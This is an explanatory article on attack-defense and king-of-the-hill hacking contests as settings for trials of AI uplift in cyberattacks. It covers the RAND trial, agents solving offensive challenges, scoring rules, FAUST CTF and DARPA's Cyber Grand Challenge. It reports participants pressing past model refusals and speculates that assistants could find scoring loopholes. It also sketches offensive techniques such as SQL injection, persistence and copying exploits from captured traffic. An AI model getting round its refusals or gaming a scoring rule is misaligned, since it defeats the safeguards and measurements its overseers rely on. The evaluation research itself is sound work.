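# Attack-defense and king-of-the-hill hacking contests as tests of AI assistance

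## What these contests are and what an uplift trial measures

In computer security, capture the flag contests have players break into software that the organizers have deliberately left open to attack. Players prove they got in by producing a flag, which is a secret string of text. The hacker convention DEF CON has held such a contest since 1996. In *CTF Events*, Janse van Rensburg and Baker (2021) studied 22 notable events closely and a public dataset of 879 statistically. They found that most are puzzle-style contests, which players call jeopardy style, with separate, fixed challenges and no opponent acting on them.

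In two other formats, teams compete directly against each other. In an attack-defense contest, every team runs copies of the same vulnerable services, patches its own and attacks the other teams' copies. In a king-of-the-hill contest, teams compete for control of one shared machine, or for the top rank on a shared task, and score for as long as they hold it. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, considers puzzles better for amateurs, partly because they cost less to set up, and attack-defense better for training professionals.

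Governments and AI companies want to know how much a language model helps a person attack a computer system, but nearly all the evidence comes from static targets. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomized trial of AI assistance in an attack-defense or king-of-the-hill contest, where participants face opponents. Existing trials have no opponents, and organizers ran the existing contests for sport, training or publicity.

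### One web service in three contests

Web puzzles often feature a flaw called SQL injection. For example, a small web shop might insert whatever a visitor types in its search box directly into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL, the database's query language, can then read rows that should be private.

In a puzzle-style contest, the organizers put one flag in a private table and publish the shop's address. A team tests the search box, notices an odd error message, works out the query behind it, reads the flag and submits it to the scoring site. The next team finds the shop just as vulnerable, because players typically cannot affect the server for anyone else. The points may depend on a value the organizers set beforehand, on speed, or on how many teams solve the challenge by the end. Under that last rule, which players call dynamic scoring, a puzzle that almost nobody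 solves is worth the most points.

In attack-defense, every team receives its own copy of the shop, including the flaw, and has to keep it running. The contest is divided into rounds of fixed length, which players call ticks and which often last a few minutes. Each round, an organizers' program called the checker uses every shop as a customer would. It places an order, searches for it, and stores a new flag in the database, perhaps as the order's delivery note. It also tries to retrieve flags it left earlier. If the order goes through and the old flags are still there, the shop counts as up. A service's availability is the share of checks it passes, and teams earn points for availability or lose points for downtime.

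A team that knows about the injection can use it to steal the new flag from each of the other shops every round. Because the attack has to be repeated so often, teams write a script that runs it against every opponent and submits the stolen flags. A team can also patch its own shop by rewriting the search so that the database treats a visitor's text as text and never as a command. The attack collects fewer flags as other teams patch. Against nine unpatched opponents, the script collects nine flags a round, or 90 over ten rounds. A team that finishes the same script after six of the nine have patched gets three a round.

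A lazy patch can also hurt the team that makes it. If a team blocks every apostrophe in the search box, that will probably stop the attack, but the checker's search for an order under the name O'Brien will fail and the shop will count as down.

In king of the hill, all the teams attack one shop on one shared machine. A team uses the injection to steal an administrator's password and log in, which gives it initial access, the first foothold on a system. It then writes its name into a file. The organizers' program reads this file at intervals and gives points to the team named there. To keep its position, the team closes the hole in the search box, changes the password, and looks for anyone else already inside. Its rivals then need a second way in, or a back door they planted earlier. In the ranked variety, teams submit better and better answers to one task instead of competing for control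 of a machine, and the team with the best answer so far holds the hill.

In practice, people use these labels more loosely than the definitions above suggest. Janse van Rensburg and Baker say the aim of attack-defense is to take and keep control of as many target machines as possible, which would also cover much of king of the hill. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) use the term in *AI In Cybersecurity Education* for contests in which teams attack and defend network services at the same time. This narrower sense is more useful for thinking about experiments because it ties a team's score to a service the team must keep running.

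### Measuring what AI adds

Uplift is how much more people achieve with AI than with ordinary tools such as web search. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define a human uplift study as one that measures how much access to or use of an AI system affects human performance on a task relative to a control group. They concede that the name is a misnomer, since some of these studies find no improvement.

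An uplift trial compares groups of people because nobody can attempt the same task for the first time both with and without AI. Researchers assign people to work with AI or without it, ideally at random, so that skilled or motivated people are not concentrated in one group. They also set a control condition, which is what the people without AI may use instead, and choose an outcome to measure, such as flags captured, attack stages completed, or minutes taken. The uplift is the average outcome in the AI group minus the average in the control group.

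An early study of hacking shows what goes wrong without random assignment. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 volunteers at Meta for *CYBERSECEVAL 3* to test the company's model, Llama 3 405B. Half were experts in offensive security; the other half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each volunteer first spent an hour on an attack challenge hosted by Hack The Box, a company that runs practice targets for hackers. They could use search engines but no language model. Each then spent an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty, with Llama in a chat window and encouragement to use it. The researchers divided the attacks into phases (scouting the network, finding a weakness, exploiting it, gaining higher privileges) and recorded how many phases people completed and how long they took.

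With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases and spent about 9 minutes and 12 seconds less on each. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and spent 1 minute and 44 seconds less on each. One expert said the AI was "as bad as I am" at such machines. None of these differences was statistically significant, because the volunteers varied so much that chance could explain them. No novice completed every phase of either challenge.

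Every participant worked without the model in the first hour and with it in the second, which makes the comparison unreliable whatever the results. Novices carried what they learned in the first hour, such as how to run a scan or which weaknesses to try, into the second, so the model's measured benefit includes that learning. Wan and colleagues list this as a possible confounder, along with two that would make the model look less helpful. The second hour ran into some participants' meetings, which put them under time pressure, and participants were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted the observers to have the complete output.

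Write A for the effect of the model, L for what an hour's practice adds (less whatever haste or tiredness takes away), and D for any remaining difference in difficulty between the two challenges. What the researchers observe is

second hour − first hour = A + L + D

and no number of extra volunteers will pull the three apart. The novices' 22% could be all practice. The experts' loss could hide a real benefit behind a slightly harder machine.

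Reversing the order for half of the volunteers would have helped. If the researchers had also balanced the challenges so that D averaged out, the change from the first hour to the second would have been A + L in the original order and −A + L in the reversed one. Subtracting the second from the first and halving the result gives A. This works only if practice carries over equally from either kind of hour, and the novices gave reason to doubt that when they said they felt they learned faster with the model. The cleaner remedy is to randomly assign each person to only one condition, though the trial then needs more people because performance varies more between people than it does for one person from one hour to the next.

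The study is history now in any case. Its participants had a 2024 chatbot that could offer advice but could not run a command.

### The trials since

The strongest randomized evidence on people attacking undefended systems comes from a trial that RAND, a research institute, ran for the UK government's AI Security Institute from September 2025 to January 2026. The trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), divided 157 participants about equally between a group with AI tools and a control group without them. The tools included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks formed three attack chains, each a sequence of steps from the start of a break-in to its end.

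Most estimates of uplift in completing a whole chain were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained participants. On the harder chains, almost nobody in either group finished, so there was little difference to find. The trial was not small for its field, since the median number of participants was 110 across the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners. The field's standards may soon become stricter. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, a tenth of the customary 0.05.

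Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough grounding or motivation to keep going but did less to speed up every later step. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These speed figures are weak evidence because they were not statistically significant and leave out everyone who failed, although AI may well have changed who failed. Half of the participants with AI had a model decline to answer, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured what people could do with the models' safeguards on, which is relevant to a member of the public with a subscription but not to someone who has got around the safeguards.

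In a later study from the same institute, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models act as AI agents, running commands and using software over many steps with little human direction. The human participants had been given eight hours and a chatbot. With the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, Claude Code solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to work around hung processes.

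The researchers did not assign people to groups or use a control group in the follow-up, so it was not a second trial. It does show that the first trial's finding of "limited uplift" from the chatbots of August 2025 is very weak evidence of what a novice could do with an agent today. RAND published the trial on May 28, 2026 and the follow-up on June 25, and stronger models have come out since. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model exploit progress that another had left on a target, so testers have to reset even an undefended machine carefully between attempts.

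The other evidence from 2026 lacks random assignment, and its results are mixed. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers NeuroGrid, a three-day puzzle contest of 36 challenges in which Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams gained a lot and less skilled teams did worse, roughly the reverse of the pattern at RAND. Both results could be true, since steering an agent through a contest is a different task from asking a chatbot for help. But teams that use agents may also have more money, curiosity and preparation, and a plain comparison can't separate the effects of those from the effect of the AI.

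Contests run by universities have the same problem. Xi and colleagues compared ways of working at CSAW, a student-run security event, and found that autonomous agents and hybrids of human and agent completed more of the challenges that call for repeated testing and tool use. But the degree of autonomy was part of each team's submission and was not randomly assigned. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live contest in which the researchers gave every participant who enrolled an account with their AI assistant, so there was no unassisted group for comparison. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) compared one student working with an agent to survey answers from 29 people who had tried the same challenges. They reasonably ran no significance tests, since they had tested the agent with only one student.

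All of these concern attack, or puzzles that stand in for it. For defense, *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) proposes a controlled study of people patching vulnerabilities with a language model's help. It hypothesizes that they will patch faster but less securely, and will still find the help useful.

### When everyone solves everything

Puzzle contests have meanwhile become worse at distinguishing between contestants. BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco, runs a long-standing contest with easy to medium challenges and a first prize of $1,500. *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a first-hand account by the security firm Include Security, reports that almost half of the players in the room had ChatGPT open in 2025. ChatGPT could solve the easy challenges that year, and only the winning team came close to a full score. In 2026, 16 teams solved everything, and every challenge had at least 25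 solves.

The top ten teams had automated the solving. The leading set-ups watched the contest site for new challenges, started several agents on each, and submitted the flag as soon as it appeared in an agent's output. Most challenges were solved within minutes of release. The firm's writer, who had come fifth in 2025 playing alone, estimated a finish of about 75th in 2026 without a language model. Using one on a $100-a-month plan, with a prompt that amounted to "solve this", the writer solved almost every challenge but still fell far short of the top ten.

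Dynamic scoring at BSidesSF awards up to ten times as many points for the hardest challenge as for the easiest, and it ranks teams by the problems that only a few of them can solve. Sixteen teams earned full scores, so speed decided the order among them. Teams get faster by running more and better agents on faster machines. The winners ran several models in parallel, including a small one that solved easy challenges quickly and a slow one that reasoned longer, while another model passed useful discoveries between them. The ranking now reflects infrastructure and budget at least as much as knowledge of security.

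The trend was already visible in March 2025, when Anthropic entered its model Claude in a Hack The Box contest. Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges and finished 30th of 161 teams.

A trial can still show uplift when the AI group gets full scores. People without AI would still fail many of the BSidesSF challenges, and the gap between the groups could be very large. But the maximum score limits how much uplift the trial can measure. If unaided players solve 60% of the challenges, no assistant can show more than 40 percentage points of uplift, and the trial cannot distinguish a good assistant from a better one, or a novice with an agent from an expert with the same agent. RAND's harder chains had the opposite problem, with both groups scoring near zero, until an agent cleared all of them a few months later. A fixed puzzle is useful for measuring uplift only while it is neither too hard nor too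 easy, and that period has become short.

AI agents have not done as well at every puzzle contest as they did at BSidesSF. Include Security reported that agents could not solve most of the challenges at harder events such as hxp and DEF CON, so the problems that resist AI still decided the winners there. That assessment is based partly on contests from 2025 and may be out of date. But in August, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that AI-augmented teams were faster on Hack The Box benchmarks, while the top human team still solved more challenges. Organizers can keep writing harder puzzles for a while, but the puzzles would have to challenge the next model, and each new set would need calibrating before anyone could use it in a trial.

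### What an opponent adds

Another person can also make a task harder. Adding a defender to the web shop, for example, changes the attacker's job. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a big challenge in a cybersecurity study was whether its lab environments were realistic enough, and Sperisen and colleagues concluded that evaluations now need active defenders.

One difference is that a puzzle's search box stays the same throughout the contest, while in attack-defense the other team patches it, perhaps badly. The attacker then has to notice that last round's script returns nothing, guess what changed, and find a way around it. An assistant that writes a working exploit in five minutes helps a lot with the first flag, but its help with later flags depends on how well it adapts to changes in the service.

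In a king-of-the-hill contest, players can also lose access they have gained, if a rival spots their login, ends the session and changes the password. Captured puzzle flags and completed stages in the RAND trial can't be lost this way. A trial of king-of-the-hill play could measure how long people keep access as well as whether they gain it, and AI might help with one but not the other. The trial would also have to account for interference between participants, because a team that uses AI to hold the machine keeps others off it.

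In an attack-defense contest, a team can also damage itself. Players can't hurt themselves by attacking a puzzle server, so a reckless agent that makes a thousand bad guesses looks as good as a careful one if it eventually gets the flag. A team that must keep its own shop running loses availability points if it breaks the shop, and switching it off would make it perfectly secure but earn no availability points. If AI help does produce quick, poor patches, the team would find out within a few rounds, when the checker reports that the shop's search no longer works or an opponent still gets in.

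## FAUST CTF: a round-based attack-defense contest between human teams

FAUST CTF is an online attack-defense contest organized by FAUST, the hacking team of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany. The 2025 contest ran for nine hours on September 27, and CTFtime, a site that publishes the results of hacking contests, lists final scores for 140 teams. The winner, saarsec from Saarland University, scored 45,005.6 points, 3% more than the runner-up. The median team scored about 12,250 and the last scored 619. First prize was €1,024, and the first team to exploit each service and write up the exploit could win €64.

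One Man Party's *FAUST CTF 2025* (2025) describes a player's experience of entering alone and finishing 42nd. Before the contest, the player counted about 300 registered teams and assumed that half would not show up, which was close to what happened. Researchers who assigned teams to conditions at registration would have to plan for similar losses, and for the possibility that teams promised an AI assistant would be more likely to show up than teams told to do without one.

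### One round

Every team starts with the same virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which holds all the contest's services. At FAUST CTF, teams host this machine themselves and connect it to a private network. In contests of this type, the network between teams usually stays closed for the first hour, according to *Playing a CTF*, a guide that ENOWARS, another German contest, adapted from FAUST's. Teams use the hour to get the machine running and read the services' code.

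The solo player spent 45 minutes of it on setup and a first look at each service. One service, birthdaygram, signed its login tokens with a secret key written into the code. Since every team had the same code, any team could forge a login on any other team's copy. The player changed the key before the network opened, because changing it later might have locked out the checker as well.

When the network opens, the organizers' game server starts the rounds. FAUST CTF's *ctf gameserver*, which other organizers can reuse, has a controller that tracks the current round and the flags due in it, a checker, and a server that receives stolen flags. The checker plants each flag by using the service normally, for example by saving a note in a new account, and keeps whatever it needs to retrieve the flag later, such as the account's password. Rival teams can reach the same login page but don't have the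 password, so they need to find a flaw in the service to get the flag.

The teams' attack scripts have to submit stolen flags quickly because the flags expire. RabaCTF, a contest run by Estonia's national team, has two-minute rounds and accepts each flag for five rounds, or ten minutes. CBS CTF has one-minute rounds and accepts each flag for ten rounds, which is also ten minutes.

Defenders can't block their rivals by address, because the organizers' router rewrites the sender's address on all game traffic, so the checker's requests and attacks seem to come from the same place. A team has to fix the service's code or filter requests by content, then wait for the next check to find out whether the change broke anything.

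The solo player defended mostly by filtering. All traffic to a service passed through a proxy, a program that can inspect requests and drop them. When the network opened, the proxies were listening on the wrong address, so every service was down, and the player lost seven rounds of availability. Another service stayed down until minute 44, when the player noticed that it did not work with the proxy's settings. No opponent caused either loss. A trial that measured only final scores would not separate such losses from those caused by attackers, although an AI assistant might well help with one kind and not the other.

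### Scoring a round by hand

Attack-defense contests generally reward teams for stealing flags, protecting their own flags and keeping services available, but organizers combine the three in different ways. The scoring rules worked through here come from outside FAUST CTF, so they will not reproduce its totals.

Suppose teams A, B and C each run the web shop described earlier and a chat server. The chat server works for every team, and nobody has found a flaw in it. Team A has found the SQL injection in the shop, patched its own copy properly and started attacking the others. Team B has noticed nothing. Team C has blocked every apostrophe in its search box, the lazy patch that stops A's attack but fails the check.

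The simplest approach is to add everything up. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of tests for AI agents, has an attack-defense format with such a rule. If no team takes full control of a machine or damages a flag, both of which have their own point values, a team's score for one round is

100 × flags stolen + 13 × services passing − 5 × services failing

Team A stole one flag and has two working services, so it gets 100 + 26 = 126 points. Team B gets 26 and team C gets 13 − 5 = 8, so C scores 18 points fewer than B even though it stopped the theft that succeeded against B. The designers call the 13 points per working service "defense points", but B keeps all of them after A steals its flag, because A only read the flag and the shop still works.

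iCTF, a contest run from the University of California, Santa Barbara, used a different rule in 2021. There are 50 points at stake each round for every team's copy of every service. If the copy is up and nobody has exploited it, its owner gets the 50 points. If it is up and other teams have exploited it, they split the 50 points among themselves. If it is down, the teams whose own copies of that service are up split them.

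With three teams and two services, the organizers award 300 points a round regardless of the outcome. Team A gets 50 for its own shop, 50 for exploiting B's, 25 as its share of the points for C's broken shop, and 50 for its chat server, for a total of 175. Team B gets 25 from C's shop and 50 for its chat server. Team C gets only the 50 for its chat server.

The table gives the points of A, B and C, in that order, for three things that C might have done about its shop.

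| What C does | Additive rule | Fixed 300-point pool |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the flaw open | 226, 26, 26 | 200, 50, 50 |
| Blocks apostrophes | 126, 26, 8 | 175, 75, 50 |
| Patches properly | 126, 26, 26 | 150, 50, 100 |

Under the additive rule, C gains no points from a proper patch, but A loses 100. With the bad patch, C loses 18 points but narrows its gap to A from 200 points to 118. A team that cares about its own total should leave the hole open, but one that wants to catch the leader might patch it. In the 300-point version, the bad patch doesn't change C's total, and a proper one adds 50 points.

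An assistant that writes quick, poor patches would therefore look harmful in one contest and harmless in the other, even if it behaved the same way in both. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by analyzing the underlying events, such as flags lost and checks failed, and treating the score as a secondary result. Team B's gain is harder to deal with. Under the pool rule, B gained 25 points without doing anything, because C broke its shop. If C had an AI assistant and B did not, the assistant's mistake would have raised the control group's score.

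Some contests also take points from the victim of a theft. Suppose the additive rule deducted five points for each thief who took a flag. With one thief, C would still do better to leave its shop open, with 21 points instead of 8. With four thieves, leaving it open would give C only 6 points, so the broken shop would be better. The best defense therefore depends on how many opponents have a working exploit, which a team may have to guess from its own traffic.

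The scoring code can also be wrong. During the first rounds of ENOWARS 3, a database query was missing a filter, so the game server counted every stolen flag toward the points of every service (Trolldemorted, 2019, *Scoring Issues, Part 1*). The organizers quickly fixed the error and recalculated the points, but they could not undo any decisions teams had made while the scoreboard was wrong.

### When the value of a flag depends on the standings

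In the examples so far, it has not mattered whether A was leading or losing when it robbed B. Some organizers make it matter, so that strong teams gain less from attacking weak ones. ctf01d, free software for running attack-defense contests, does this by rank. A stolen flag is worth one point if the victim is above the thief on the scoreboard. If the victim is below, the flag is worth

1 − (victim's place − thief's place) ÷ (number of teams − 1)

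In the three-team contest, a flag that A steals from B is worth one point if A ranks behind B, half a point if A is first and B second, and nothing if A is first and B last. Each team also gets one point for each of its own flags that nobody steals. With A first, B second and C third, the round would give A 2.5 points, B one and C one, if their availability had been perfect until then.

The software then multiplies each service's points by that service's availability, so C's broken shop would also reduce any shop points C had earned earlier. The software accepts a stolen flag only from a team whose own copy of the same service is up, so C could not have scored with a shop exploit while its search box was broken, even if it had one.

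The rank rule has large effects in a field the size of FAUST's. If the first-place and last-place teams among 140 each stole one flag from every opponent, the last-place team would get 139 points and the leader would get 69. The leader would get fewer because the flags it steals are worth almost a full point from teams near the top of the table and almost nothing from teams near the bottom. The last-place team could outscore the leader by stealing one flag from each of only 70 opponents, which would give it 70 points.

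ForcAD, another free system, bases a flag's value on the gap in points between attacker and victim. Under the rules of CBS CTF, which runs on ForcAD, each team has a separate score for each service, and an attacker gets more for a flag the further the victim's score on that service is above the attacker's. There are no defense points, but the organizers multiply a team's score on each service by the share of time the service was up. According to ForcAD's manual, a service's score starts at 2,500 by default, and organizers can change that number along with settings for "hardness" and "inflation". The same theft may therefore earn different points in two contests that use ForcAD.

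These rules probably make the game better, since a team that falls behind can still catch up, but they make uplift harder to measure. If AI helps a team rise in the rankings, each further flag is worth less, so the team's points understate how many more flags it is stealing. A trial under either system would need the log of individual flags, including who took each one, from whom and when.

### Head starts, copied exploits and easy targets

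One problem with flag counts is that they depend heavily on when a team finds its first working attack. In attack-defense, a team that finishes an exploit in the first hour can use it in every round for the rest of the day, whereas a puzzle may count as one solve whether it is solved in the first hour or the fifth.

In an invented but plausible contest, eight hours of open play are divided into 160 three-minute rounds. At the start, 100 opponents are vulnerable to some exploit, and steady patching reduces that to 20 by the end. A team that attacks from the first round collects about 9,600 flags. A team that starts four hours later collects 3,200, a third as many in half the time, because it also missed the rounds when most opponents were still unpatched. If an AI assistant let the slower team start one hour sooner, it would collect 4,500 flags, or 41% more. That would be a real gain in the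 contest but a poor estimate of how much better the team had become at finding flaws.

At FAUST CTF, attacks on the birthdaygram service started as soon as the network opened. The solo player already knew about the shared key but not that the service hid its flags in the color values of images. The player's exploit was running two and a half hours later. Teams that had worked this out at the start had been collecting flags the whole time.

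Final margins are consistent with this picture but don't prove it. The winner of FAUST CTF finished 3% ahead of the second team in 2025, while CTFtime shows leads of 17% in 2023 and 52% in 2021. At saarCTF, a similar contest run by saarsec, the 2024 winner was 57% ahead. One lucky early find, repeated for hours, could produce a lead that large, but so could being much better at everything.

Automation turns one discovery into thousands of flags, and it can make up for a shortage of people. The solo player had four virtual machines ready, one each for the vulnerable services, the attacks, the traffic analysis and the network connection, and a written script of everything to do at the start. With this setup, the player finished ahead of 98 teams, including an Austrian team with several members, but did not think winning was realistic because one person could not work on all the services at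 once.

Teams also learn from being attacked. An exploit reaches the victim's machine over the network, so a victim that records its traffic can often work out what the attacker did and use the same exploit against the other teams. Players have long done this. Order of the Overflow, which ran DEF CON's contest from 2018 to 2021, wrote in *A New Order for a New Era* that it wanted teams to spend "less time ripping exploits off the wire, and more time hacking hard". It also reserved the right to retire a service that teams had exhausted, after which old exploits against it would earn no more points.

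In the proxy's logs, the solo player at FAUST CTF found an attack on cake, a service written in the old business language COBOL. The player rebuilt the attack by hand and was using it four and a half hours into the contest. A program the player had written for a master's thesis was supposed to do this automatically by sorting recorded traffic and reconstructing complete exploit scripts. It was no use that day because it needed more memory than the player's cloud provider would rent to a new customer.

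Players can't always copy an exploit from the traffic they see. Some teams split their traffic into fragments to make it harder to read. Another exploit that hit the solo player relied on cryptography, and the player could not reconstruct it from the traffic. Patching against observed attacks doesn't always work either. The player's filters blocked some attacks on cake, but many still got through until the end.

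Copying may be the format's most awkward feature for an uplift trial. Suppose a team with AI finds an exploit after one hour, and a team without AI would have needed four. If the two never met, researchers would measure a three-hour advantage. But in the contest, the AI team attacks the other team, which finds the exploit in its logs and is using it by the end of the second hour. The measured advantage falls to one hour, although the assistant was just as useful. This effect, called interference, usually makes the AI look less helpful than it was. It could also make the AI look more helpful if assistants turn out to be especially good at reading captured traffic, since the AI teams would then benefit most from other teams' discoveries.

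Researchers could reduce the problem by recording when each team first exploited each service and whether that team had already received the same attack. A team that had not received the attack must have found it on its own or been told about it. Researchers could do this from the traffic records, at least for recognizable exploits, but it would take a lot of careful matching.

Scores are also hard to compare between contests because the number and skill of the teams vary. Attackers can steal flags in every round from a team that never patches, so the same exploit yields many more flags in a field full of beginners. RabaCTF had 19 teams in 2025 and FAUST CTF had 140. If each service held one flag per round, an attacker that stole from every opponent would collect 18 flags per service and round at RabaCTF and 139 at FAUST CTF. Comparing the share of opponents an attacker stole from would correct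 for the number of teams but not for how well they defend themselves.

RabaCTF and CBS CTF both include an extra machine that no team plays, and RabaCTF's players can use theirs to test whether an exploit works. Since nobody patches this machine, researchers could log attacks on it to see when a team's exploit first worked, then compare that with how long the exploit kept working against opponents who were defending themselves. This would clearly show if an AI helped only with getting the exploit to work.

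Some disruptions affect nearly every team. At FAUST CTF, the cake service went down at almost all teams at about the same time. The organizers took about 45 minutes to announce that their checker was not at fault, and a restart fixed the solo player's copy. Players who rated saarCTF 2025 on CTFtime mostly praised it, but several complained about network trouble, and one wrote that dealing with the infrastructure was harder than the contest. Shared outages like these don't favor one group in a trial by design, but they give an advantage to whichever team happens to try a restart first.

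### AI agents in these contests

Nobody appears to have published results for AI agents playing in FAUST CTF, or in a similar large online contest between human teams, in 2025 or 2026. Some of the 140 teams very likely used AI, given how common it was at BSidesSF in 2025, but the final standings list team names and points and not tools, so they don't show which teams used it or whether it helped. CTFtime listed another edition of FAUST CTF for September 26, 2026.

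In the closest published work, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents played each other in 15-minute matches at Hack The Box, where each side had one machine to defend and one to attack. This is a much smaller game than FAUST CTF. With only two sides, an agent can't steal flags from a weak third team, or copy one opponent's exploit and use it against a hundred others.

A large contest gives a team far more work than it can do at once, so it might also reveal a benefit of AI that short matches can't. The solo player worked on only a few of the services in depth. An agent assigned to each of the others could have watched for outages, read the code and tried exploits from the logs, even if it was no more skilled than the player. This would be real uplift in a trial, but a second human teammate might have provided the same benefit. Researchers would have to hold team size constant, and preferably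 include some unassisted teams with an extra member, to find out how many additional people would help a team as much as an assistant does.

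## The Cyber Grand Challenge: machines attacking and patching in 2016

In Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, an attack-defense contest in which every player was a machine. More than 100 teams had tried to qualify. The seven finalists had built systems that could find, exploit and patch software flaws, and nobody could intervene once the contest started. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won $2 million. Xandra, from the team TECHx, won $1 million, and Mechanical Phish, from Shellphish, a group of hackers based at the University of California, Santa Barbara, won $750,000 (DARPA, 2016).

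These systems relied mainly on fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash, and on symbolic execution, which works out what input would lead a program to a particular line of code. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) attributes 67% of the bugs Mayhem found to fuzzing and the rest to symbolic execution. None of the systems used a language model, so the results don't show what AI can do now. They are useful for designing a trial, though, because DARPA released the data and one finalist worked out how its score would have changed under other strategies.

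### Exploits and patches run by referees

DARPA ran the services and the attacks itself, which avoided many accidents like the solo player's wrong proxy setting at FAUST CTF. The services ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA built for the contest and described as "incompatible with any other software in the world". A program could make only seven kinds of request to DECREE, such as receiving data or asking for memory, compared with several hundred on Linux, and it could not save files. Many members of Team Shellphish considered this simplicity the main reason the contest was possible with the technology of the time (*Cyber Grand Shellphish*, 2017).

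The systems attacked each other only through the referees' computers, which ran each submitted exploit against the chosen rival in the next round, up to ten times a round. A patch went live two rounds after a system submitted it. In the round before it went live, the service was down, and every rival could download the patched program and look for remaining flaws.

An exploit could succeed by crashing the service with particular values in two of the processor's registers, which stood in for running the attacker's own code. It could also succeed by leaking four consecutive bytes from a page of secret data that changed every time the program started, which is close to stealing a flag. The designers describe these rules in *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018). They supplied all the random numbers in the game from a known starting value, so rerunning a round with the same inputs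 should produce the same scores.

This arrangement would suit an experimenter because the referees know when each exploit first worked and against whom, which at FAUST CTF someone would have to reconstruct from recorded traffic. They can also keep an exploit and run it later against a patch it wasn't tried on during the contest. But the arrangement leaves out a lot of what attackers do. DECREE had no login to keep and no disk to hide a back door on, and the referees delivered every attack. An assistant that helped people keep access to a system would have shown no benefit there.

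### One service in numbers

For each service in each round, a team's score was

100 × availability × security × evaluation

and its total was the sum over all services and rounds. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the final, counts 96 rounds in a little over nine hours.

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two measures, functionality and performance. Functionality depended on the share of the organizers' tests that the service passed. Performance depended on how much more memory, processor time, elapsed time or file space the service used than the original program. The organizers divided the increase in file size by four, then counted only the largest of the increases. An increase of up to 5% did not lower the score.

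Security was 2 if no rival exploited the service in that round and 1 otherwise. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the team exploited through the same service, so it ranged from 1 to 2.

Suppose a team patches a flaw by adding checks throughout a program. All the tests still pass, but they now take 230 seconds of processor time instead of 200. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set*, a guide for competitors, gives the time overhead as the new time divided by the old, minus 1, which here is 15%. Memory use has risen by 4%. The file is 40% bigger, which counts as a 10% overhead. The largest overhead is therefore 15%, well past the 5% allowance. DARPA did not tell the teams how it turned overheads into performance scores in the final, so this example assumes that 15% reduces performance, and therefore availability, to 0.8.

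If the patch works and the team has no exploit of its own, the service now earns 100 × 0.8 × 2 × 1 = 160 points a round. The original program earns 200 points in a round when nobody exploits it and 100 when somebody does. The totals in the table cover ten rounds, which was the shortest time a service stayed in the game, and include the round of downtime for a patch.

| What the team does | Nobody has an exploit | A rival exploits the original every round |
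|---|---|---|
| Leaves the service alone | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Installs a patch that costs no speed | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Installs the slow patch | 1,440 | 1,440 |

If the chance that a rival has an exploit is p, leaving the service alone scores 2,000 − 1,000p on average, so the fast patch is worth installing only if p is above 20%, and the slow one only if p is above 56%. In the final, the systems proved 20 of the 82 services vulnerable, or 24%. On these numbers, even a perfect patch installed in advance would have barely improved the average score. If the first exploit came late, the patch would have had fewer rounds to make up for the points lost by installing it.

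The rule multiplies its factors, so an attack's value also depends on the attacker's own defense. An exploit that works against three of six rivals adds 100 points a round if the attacker's copy of the service is secure, 50 if somebody is exploiting it, and nothing if it is down. Under the additive rule in the FAUST CTF example, stolen flags are worth the same in all three cases.

### What the designers wanted and what they got

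Price and colleagues multiplied the factors so that no team could win by being good at only one thing. They measured speed and memory use because many real security products that slow systems down do not become widely used. They also hoped that a tight performance limit would push teams to repair the flaw itself instead of adding general protections to the whole program.

The last of these hopes failed. The contest's programs were so small that one extra page of memory could look like a large increase, so the organizers gave teams some slack by padding each program with a PDF file and a pointless calculation on it. Teams could delete the padding and use the freed resources for general protections. Many patched programs ended up using fewer resources than the originals.

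The round of downtime was meant to discourage teams from replacing their services constantly, and it did make some of them hold back. A limit on the number of attacks prevented teams from flooding each other with traffic. But a failed exploit carried no penalty, so a few teams launched generic ones whenever they had nothing better. One system guessed at the secret bytes and was right once. Another team's exploits went into an endless loop after they had scored, which used up the victim's processor time and could slow its other services. Price and colleagues did not measure whether this reduced anyone's score.

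In a trial, people with an AI assistant would also look for loopholes like these, and the assistant might be good at finding them. That could raise their scores without making them better at attacking or defending anything outside the contest. The designers advise testing a scoring rule in advance against imaginary teams that only attack, only defend or do nothing.

### How Mayhem won while it was offline

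Mayhem won with 270,042 points, 3% more than Xandra's 262,036, despite being out of action for a large part of the contest. It captured its last flag in round 49. Team Shellphish says Mayhem was offline for most of the second half of the game, while Computerworld reported that it was disabled for most of the last 30 rounds.

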